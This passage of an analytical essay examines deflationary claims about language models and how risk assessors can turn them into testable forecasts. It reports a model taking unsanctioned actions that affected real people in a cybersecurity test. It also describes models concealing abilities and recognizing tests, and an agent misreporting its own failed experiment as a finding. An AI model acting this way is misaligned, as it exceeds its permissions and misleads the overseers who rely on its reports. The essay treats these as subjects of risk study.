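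In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, analyses like Nikankin and colleagues' should become much easier, but knowing what each neuron responds to still wouldn't explain how thousands of them produce one answer.

Partial explanations are already useful, because a model's answers can wrongly suggest either that it retrieves or that it doesn't. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making models forget hazardous information and found that most seemed to hide the information without removing it. So a model may fail to give an answer it has stored, just as the modular addition network failed on new pairs while it was building a way to solve them.

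Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less of a substitute for examining its internals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model solves a problem that way, only its internals could show whether it took intermediate steps.

Settling a dispute about retrieval doesn't always require a complete account of the model, though. The test with Texas and California settled a question about one prompt while leaving most of Haiku unexplained. A single well-tested counterexample can refute the deflationist claim that models never take intermediate steps, but testing the claim that they seldom do requires a representative sample of prompts, which current methods can't provide.

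### Can a model retrieve an algorithm?

If researchers found that a language model contains a complete procedure for adding long numbers, a deflationist could reply that the model retrieved the procedure. Chollet's description of models as retrieving vector programs already allows for this reply. Whether it makes a substantive claim depends on where the deflationist thinks the procedure came from.

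If she means that the procedure was in the training text, she may be wrong. The modular addition network learned from pairs of numbers and their sums, with no mention of circles or cosines, so it can't have copied its method from the data. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also fit her claim poorly. The web must contain thousands of explanations of column addition, yet the models used a patchwork of rules that no textbook teaches. Someone who thought that models mainly reproduce published methods would have predicted a method closer to the textbook one.

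If she means only that the procedure is stored in the weights and runs when a question requires it, she is right, but a pocket calculator also stores its procedure and runs it on request. In this sense, everything a trained network does counts as retrieval, and no discovery about its internals could show otherwise.

Under the second meaning, as with the child's column addition, she can also no longer infer from "it only retrieves" that a model will fail on new cases, which was the prediction that made retrieval worth arguing about. She has to identify the procedure and work out where it stops working. For a bag of heuristics, that might be wherever too few rules apply. She could also claim that models select and combine stored procedures but can't create new ones. To test that, she would have to say beforehand what counts as a new procedure and what counts as a combination of old ones.

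Finding an algorithm inside a language model isn't enough to show that the model understands, either. The modular addition network generalizes almost perfectly by a method its makers didn't teach it, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands numbers. An inflationist who treats an algorithm inside a language model as evidence of understanding has to explain what the model has that this network lacks, and what researchers would expect to find inside the model if it didn't understand.

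## What can a risk assessment use from a deflationary account?

A risk assessor estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm, and how bad the harm could be, so that someone can decide whether to release the system or rely on it. She can do this without knowing whether the system understands anything, but she needs forecasts of what it will do. A forecast she can use specifies:

- the behaviour, which may be harmful (breaking into a computer network) or protective (refusing to help someone break in)
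- the tasks and conditions, including the software the model works with and how many attempts it gets
- how often the behaviour will occur
- which models the forecast covers, and until when
- what result would show that it was wrong.

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It supports this with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is about whether models reason or understand. A deflationary account could still support some of them, but only if it predicted what models can't or won't do.

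### Three slogans and a forecast

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects that last several weeks. This forecast has most of the items on the list, while three common deflationary statements have far fewer.

| Statement | Behaviour and tasks | How often, and until when | What would show it wrong |
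|---|---|---|---|
| "It is bounded by its training data" | Failure at anything "outside" the data | Always, but the boundary moves with each new training run | Success outside the data, once someone defines "outside" |
| "It is brittle on new cases" | Failure at whatever it is doing, on "new" cases | Not stated | Steady performance on new cases, once someone defines "new" |
| "It only imitates" | Anything that people have described doing | Not stated | Nothing |
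| METR's forecast | Failure to complete frontier projects of several weeks without people | Often enough to be unreliable, for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 reliably completes such projects alone |

METR's forecast would be better with a number in place of "reliably", but a reader can tell roughly what would refute it.

Suppose a model is bounded by its training data, in the sense that it can only combine published methods. It could still do a great deal, since the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came mostly from published methods. People have also published a lot about fraud, sabotage and breaking into computers. An assessor can therefore rely on the bound only for harms that require an unpublished method, and she would have to show that the harm she is worried about is one of them.

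Brittleness makes a model less dangerous if it's used to attack unfamiliar computer networks, but it makes a medical program more dangerous to unfamiliar patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. The tool wasn't a language model, but this is a claim of brittleness that a risk assessment can use, because it names a task and gives a failure rate that directly measures the harm.

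### Turning "brittle" into a forecast

An assessor might worry that a model could break into company networks, and a deflationist might tell her that the risk is small because models are brittle on new cases. They could turn his claim into a forecast in five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

1. *Tasks.* Security experts build 200 simulated networks after the developer has finished collecting training data. In each one, the model gets a single attempt of eight hours to reach a protected file, always with the same software.
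2. *Distance.* The experts describe in writing how someone could break into each network. A program unconnected with the model converts these descriptions into vectors, and does the same for every account of a break-in that it can find in the training data. The distance of a task is one minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the closest one from the training data, so a copy would have distance 0. The experts design 100 tasks to be near (below 0.2) and 100 to be far (above 0.4).
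3. *Success rate.* The deflationist expects the model to succeed on about 60 percent of the near tasks and at most 5 percent of the far ones.
4. *Threshold.* He agrees that he was wrong if the model succeeds on more than 10 of the far tasks.
5. *Expiry.* The forecast covers models released before July 2027.

The threshold allows for some chance variation. If the model's true success rate on far tasks is 5 percent, it has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding on more than 10 out of 100. If its true rate is 20 percent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding on 10 or fewer. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which is only roughly true of networks built by the same experts.

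The experts also have to make the near and far tasks equally difficult, for example by choosing networks that take skilled people about the same time to break into. Otherwise a low score on the far tasks might only show that they were harder. If the model did just as badly on the near tasks, it would be bad at breaking into networks in general, and the result would not support the idea that distance matters.

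For the second step, an outsider without the training data could use an index of public text, such as the one Liu and colleagues built, but some tasks would then be closer to the real training data than they appeared. The deflationist has to accept the index before the test, because otherwise he can blame any surprising success on a document missing from it.

Even a successful forecast of this kind doesn't settle how large the risk is. The assessor still has to find out how far real networks are from the training data. Suppose, ignoring those in between, that 10 percent of them are near and 90 percent far. The expected success rate on a randomly chosen network is then

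0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%.

If 80 percent are near and 20 percent far, it is 49 percent. In both situations, the model is equally brittle and the original remark that models are brittle on new cases is true.

Attackers can also try many times. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

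If a model's attacks succeed once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is more than 99 percent. Such a model could be very dangerous to whoever it attacked, even though most people would call it brittle because it fails 999 times out of 1,000.

Protective behaviour can be brittle too. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests that resemble the examples in its safety training, but only 60 percent of the rest. This gap makes the model more dangerous. An assessor told only that a model is "brittle on new cases" can't tell whether an unfamiliar situation will make an attack fail or a refusal fail.

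### Why limits on ability carry weight

A model can't cause a harm that requires an ability it lacks, whatever its aims are and however poor its safeguards. This makes evidence about ability especially useful when the other evidence is weak. The probability that a model causes some harm can be written as

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and tries).

If the probability that the model is able is 0.01, the product can't exceed 0.01, even if the model is certain to try and the safeguards are certain to fail. If the probability that it is able is 0.5, the assessor can still get 0.01, for instance with a 0.1 chance that it tries and a 0.2 chance that the safeguards fail. But her conclusion then depends on those two probabilities, which are much harder to estimate.

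METR's view of Anthropic's models in October 2026 depended mostly on the first factor. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying evidence.

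An inflationist can accept a verdict that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited, even though a deflationist might feel vindicated by it. The model might reason and still lack the abilities to do serious harm, just as a ten-year-old can reason but isn't considered a threat to a power grid.

METR also didn't derive its capability forecasts from a theory of what language models are. For its June forecast, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, looked at the trend across earlier models, and got a little more information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR said it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone because it would have needed more hard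 tasks.

Forecasts like this go out of date quickly. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

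Tests show what a model can do now, but a good deflationary theory might give an assessor a reason to expect some limit to last. The assessor should want to see such a theory succeed before relying on it. Kambhampati's and Chollet's theories were two of the best candidates, and neither predicted a limit that lasted.

A model may do worse in a test of ability than it could. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models might have stronger concealed abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes. A deflationist who thinks that models have no aims still has reason to consider this, because a model can have a hidden ability without having any aims, as in Shone and Dunlap's experiments on making models forget hazardous information.

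### Harm by imitation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The effects on them were the same whether the model had reasoned about its actions or had imitated something in its training text.

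When software connects a model to bank accounts, computers or people, imitating an action can amount to performing it. If a program imitates an employee's payment order and sends it to the bank, the bank will transfer the money. The word "only" in "it only imitates" is misleading in such cases because it suggests that the imitation has no effects of its own, as when an actor on stage pretends to pay for a drink.

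It also matters whom the model imitates. The training text describes both careful accountants and embezzlers, so "it only imitates" would be true of a model that behaved like either. Anyone reassured by the phrase is probably assuming that the model will imitate the careful accountants.

An imitation account could support a forecast if its defender said what triggers the imitation. For example, she might claim that models misbehave when their situation resembles well-known stories about rogue AI. Researchers could test this with pairs of scenarios that offer the same opportunity to misbehave, one written like such a story and the other like routine office work. She might predict misbehaviour in at least 20 percent of the story versions and at most 5 percent of the office versions. Similar rates in the two groups would count against her claim.

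The result would also help an assessor choose a remedy. If the resemblance to stories matters, developers could try removing those stories from the training data or adding different ones. This is unlikely to help much if the model misbehaves just as often in the office version. So explanations can matter to risk because they affect what to expect in untested situations, even though the harm from a past action doesn't depend on them.

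### Harms that run through people

Deflationists have made more useful forecasts about how people respond to language models than about what the models can't do. Bender regards "stochastic parrot" as a description, but the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase also warned of specific harms that researchers can look for. Bender and colleagues expected readers to see meaning in fluent text and trust it more than they should. They also expected models to absorb and amplify the biases in their training text, and people to repeat those biases or train new models on them.

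The paper gives a real example of misplaced trust in fluent output. Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and the Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have made someone check the original, but this one read like an ordinary sentence.

Researchers could test the forecast about trust by giving people the same false statement in fluent and in clumsy writing. The forecast would be wrong if people believed both versions equally often. Harm also depends on how often people check what they read. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 20 percent of its answers, and users check 90 percent of the answers and catch every mistake in those. Then 2 percent of the answers contain mistakes that users miss. If a better model makes mistakes in only 5 percent of its answers, but users have come to trust it and check only 40 percent,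 the figure rises to 3 percent. The harm Bender and colleagues warned about can therefore grow as models improve, whereas most other deflationary forecasts become less credible.

An assessor can also measure whether a model amplifies bias. If 80 percent of the nurses in the training text are women, and 95 percent of the nurses in the model's stories are, the model has amplified the pattern. If the stories also had 80 percent, the model would only have reproduced the pattern, and a lower figure would count against amplification. Later training could raise or lower the figure, so an assessor should measure the finished product and not just the base model.

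Later critics have added similar forecasts. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that overreliance on chatbots causes people to lose skills. A company could test this by giving a chatbot to a random half of its new programmers and, a year later, comparing how well the two groups work without it.

The 2021 paper doesn't state how often these harms will occur or by when, so an assessor would have to add estimates of both before she could use its warnings. But the warnings don't depend on the paper's view of meaning. People could trust a machine too much even if it understood every word, and a machine that reasons could still be biased. The warnings are therefore useful even to assessors who disagree with Bender about language models. For the same reason, they would provide little evidence for her view if they came true, because an inflationist could have expected the same harms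 and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### Work that is hard to mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat these tests regularly with newer models and better supporting software, so later results could publicly show their claim to be wrong.

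Kapoor and colleagues' claim is about performance, so it doesn't make them deflationists. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But Kambhampati's revised account, on which reasoning models learn from a verifier's signal, gives a reason to expect such a gap. Programs can check a proof or run code, but no program can reliably tell whether a research question was worth asking. If he is right, models should improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answers. An assessor can use that forecast because she can often find out in advance whether such a program exists.

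It is harder to show that the gap is growing than to show that it exists. Researchers would need a fixed set of tasks of each kind and a common scale, such as the percentage of tasks on which the work meets a professional's standard. If scores rose from 70 to 90 percent on verifiable tasks in a year and from 30 to 40 percent on open-ended tasks, the gap would have grown from 40 points to 50. If the open-ended score had risen to 50 percent or more instead, the claim that the gap is growing would have failed for that year. Researchers would also need verifiable tasks hard enough to keep the model well below 100 percent, because the gap can hardly grow once the model gets close to that limit.

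Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

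*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November test. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. High benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to this kind of work, which fits the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe.

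The case for a *growing* gap is weaker. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65 to 82 percent in under a month, which is very fast progress on messy work. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for studying what people still have to do, but if a test drops tasks as models master them, models could keep failing every task on it while taking over more and more of the work. Anyone using the test to track the gap should keep counting the old tasks.

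The gap is somewhat reassuring about harmful plans that need months of good judgement with little feedback. It is not very reassuring about computer break-ins, because success, such as reaching a protected file, is easy to check. Some protective work, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, is also open-ended, so a gap could leave models better at attacking systems than at helping people defend them.

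### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Researchers can also forecast a model's success without taking a position on whether it retrieves or reasons. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe tasks by what they demand and models by how much of each demand they can handle. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, subject knowledge and monitoring one's own thinking, and had a language model use them to rate the questions in 63 tasks. They then used the results of 15 language models on these questions to estimate the level of each demand at which a given model's chance of success falls to 50%.

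Suppose a model can handle level 4 in logical reasoning but only level 2 in recognizing what it doesn't know. It should be able to answer a question that requires level 3 reasoning and level 1 recognition of what it doesn't know. It probably couldn't answer one that requires the same level of reasoning but level 4 recognition. An assessor could rate each step of a harmful plan in the same way to find the one the model is least likely to manage.

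Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. Their predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks they had not used to fit the predictor. The results on those tasks and benchmarks matter most to an assessor, who usually wants to know about a task that nobody has tested yet.

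The method predicts whether a model would succeed if it tried, but not how often the model will attempt something harmful or refuse a request. The models in the study are old, and ability levels would have to be measured for each new model. The tasks came from benchmarks with answers that someone could mark, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

One of the 18 scales rates how unusual a question is, which is close to what deflationists mean by distance from the training data. Researchers could test whether the deflationary account adds something by removing that scale, refitting the predictor and measuring how much worse it does on new tasks. If it does much worse, familiarity matters in a way that difficulty and subject knowledge don't capture, and a risk assessor should measure it. If it does about as well, the assessor can leave familiarity out of her forecasts, whether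 or not the model retrieves its answers.
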